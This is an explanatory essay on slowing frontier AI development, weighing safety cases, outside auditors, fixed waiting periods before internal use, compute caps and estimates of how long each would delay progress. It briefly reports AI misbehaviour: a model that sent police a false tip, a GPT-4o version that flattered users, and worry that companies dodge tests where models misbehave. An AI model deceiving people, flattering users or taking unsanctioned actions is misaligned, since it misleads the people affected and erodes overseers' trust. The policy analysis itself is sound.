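One objection is that AI development can be dangerous even without deployment. Someone might steal a model, or just the methods for building it, from a company that never deployed anything dangerous. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly argues that tests before release do little about theft and nothing about employees who have already misused a model internally.

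Westover also fears that relying on a safety case would mean slowing down too late. A driver who knows exactly where a cliff edge is should still slow down early, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Rivals will also find it hard to believe a company that only promises to stop later. Slowing down now is a more convincing signal because it requires a sacrifice. And if the need to stop arises without warning, governments may have too little time to agree on anything.

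But perhaps the biggest problem is that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve the models. Westover expects dangerous models to go ahead with auditors' approval, much as the Nimrod did. Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, and companies might avoid tests in which a model could misbehave.

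Westover accepts that risk assessment is important for deciding how fast to go, but concedes that safety cases could stop progress for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. Whether weak science leads to too many approvals or too few depends largely on the burden of proof. Auditors will rarely stop a model if they need proof of danger to do so, whereas requiring developers to prove safety before proceeding may hold them up for years. Westover predicts too many approvals because of the commercial pressure, and Boeing's treatment of its test pilot's slow reaction makes that believable.

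The criticism applies less to Amodei's plan than to safety cases alone. His assessments would start with training, cover security, and come with a waiting period that applies whatever the assessors conclude. But they would still depend on the same immature science.

Lifland and colleagues described a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as probably the ideal system if governments could run it well. Their example allowed each company less than a 1% risk per month of causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). Assessors also probably could not tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1% or 5%. Expert teams disagreed by far more than that about a truck's loading arm, even though the device had decades of accident records.

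### Waiting before internal use

A fixed waiting period avoids some of these problems because it slows a company down even if the reviewers find nothing. It combines a review with a slowdown. Reviewers get guaranteed time with a model, and the company can't shorten the wait by persuading them that the model is safe.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model. For a set number of days, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. If the wait also blocked training, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in their methods would pile up until training resumed.

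Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can still use the model for other work.

The length of the wait is hard to choose. Ten days would improve on some past reviews. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview and seven with a version of GPT-4.5. But problems that involve long tasks, a model's memory or many copies working together may take much longer to appear. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false tip.

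Someone must also decide which models have to wait. The rule would cover any model "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait, so a company couldn't avoid it through a series of small improvements. But people could disagree about what counts as "substantially", as they did about whether Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of two. An auditor could also allow early use in an emergency, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage, which would give companies an incentive to claim that there is an emergency.

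Safety testing may teach engineers how to build a stronger model, so the line between permitted and forbidden work won't always be clear. A waiting period also doesn't protect against theft, since the finished model is on the company's computers from its first day.

### How much would a delay slow AI?

On 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect its models from theft and improve alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

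Lifland estimates from his modelling that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the later run should produce a better model than the earlier one would have. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a company can lose customers because of a delay that doesn't slow the technology much.

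Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

Researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, which limits the delay. Suppose a company's newest model makes its research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the best model it may use makes it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company still does as much work as it would have done in 45 days with the newest model. The wait delays research more when models improve quickly. If the newest model made research 20 times as fast and the older one five times, the company would do only 15 days' worth.

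A limit on computing power could slow development more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for research to make models more capable, with independent auditors checking that they comply. It estimates that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year.

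| Measure | Estimated delay | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) | Dangerous abilities |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months (Lifland) | AI fully automates AI research |
| 60-day wait | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence |
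| 15% limit on computing power | About 1 year (Larsen and Dean) | Intelligence explosion |

These estimates are highly uncertain, and they don't confirm each other because both are linked to the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock used its model, and Larsen and Dean published on its blog. If AI contributes less to research than the model assumes, a waiting period will delay progress less, though people will also have more time even without one.

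Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of the first extra year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing to 85, and would stop the car instead.

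elifland and romeo (2026) write in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a limit on computing power would act at once, while a waiting period has more long-term benefits. They would ideally combine the two. Westover suggests a much longer wait of six months as one possible stopgap.

### Rivals, lost benefits and learning from use

The most common objection to slowing AI development is that a rival won't slow down too. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Trump rejected the idea in September because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused supporters of "fearmongering". John Strand, who runs a security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too.

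Westover puts the American lead at several months. If so, the United States could probably wait 14 days without losing its lead, even if China didn't slow down. A year's delay would be longer than the lead, but China might slow down too, because much of its progress depends on American work. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American companies slowed down, China would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research and other work, that advantage should matter more than a few months' lead.

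These arguments make a short American slowdown look feasible, but they don't show that the United States could slow down alone for the many years that Lifland wants. A slowdown that long would almost certainly require an international agreement, and each side would need a way to check the other's compliance. According to Scientific American, Anthropic suggested such a mechanism earlier in 2026, loosely modeled on missile treaties. Anthropic said that the leading companies would have to show credibly that they had slowed down.

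A delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, even a few months' delay could lead to many deaths. This is a good reason not to slow down for longer than necessary, though a catastrophe would also prevent those patients from being cured.

The remaining objection is that people learn less about AI if they can't use it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release can make matters worse, because the company keeps using the model to build stronger ones while outside researchers, defenders against cyberattacks and politicians fall further behind. By mid-2026, Anthropic had been using its Claude Mythos model internally for four months without a public release. The post recommends delaying a release only if the company also slows development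 and internal use.

That recommendation comes with acknowledged doubts, since releasing a model lets rivals use it for their own research, and delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. But the argument exposes a weakness in any review that can stop only the release. Such a review might keep a dangerous model from the public while still letting its developer use it to help design the next one.

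### What only time can provide

A review with the power to stop a model can prevent a particular mistake without a general slowdown, as long as reviewers find the fault and someone acts on it. For example, reviewers could have held back the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and refused to let a test run on the open internet without reliable monitoring.

But a review can't provide a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. If an auditor finds that foreign spies could steal a model, engineers still have to redesign the company's security, which may take longer than the six weeks Anthropic gave itself. A legislature that learns of a new danger has to draft and debate a law, then set up an agency to enforce it. If companies release several stronger models in the meantime, the law may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

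A slowdown does not by itself produce safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from research on more capable models. In one case, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the company develops at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point.

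So some of the benefit people expect from a slowdown might come from doing more safety research at the current pace of AI development. But Gan's model limits how long any new ability can be delayed, so it doesn't test a long slowdown. It also leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe. Nor would extra computing power make a legislature work faster.

A slowdown could also make the reviews more useful. If new models arrived less often, reviewers could finish a long laboratory trial of a model while it was still the most capable one in use.
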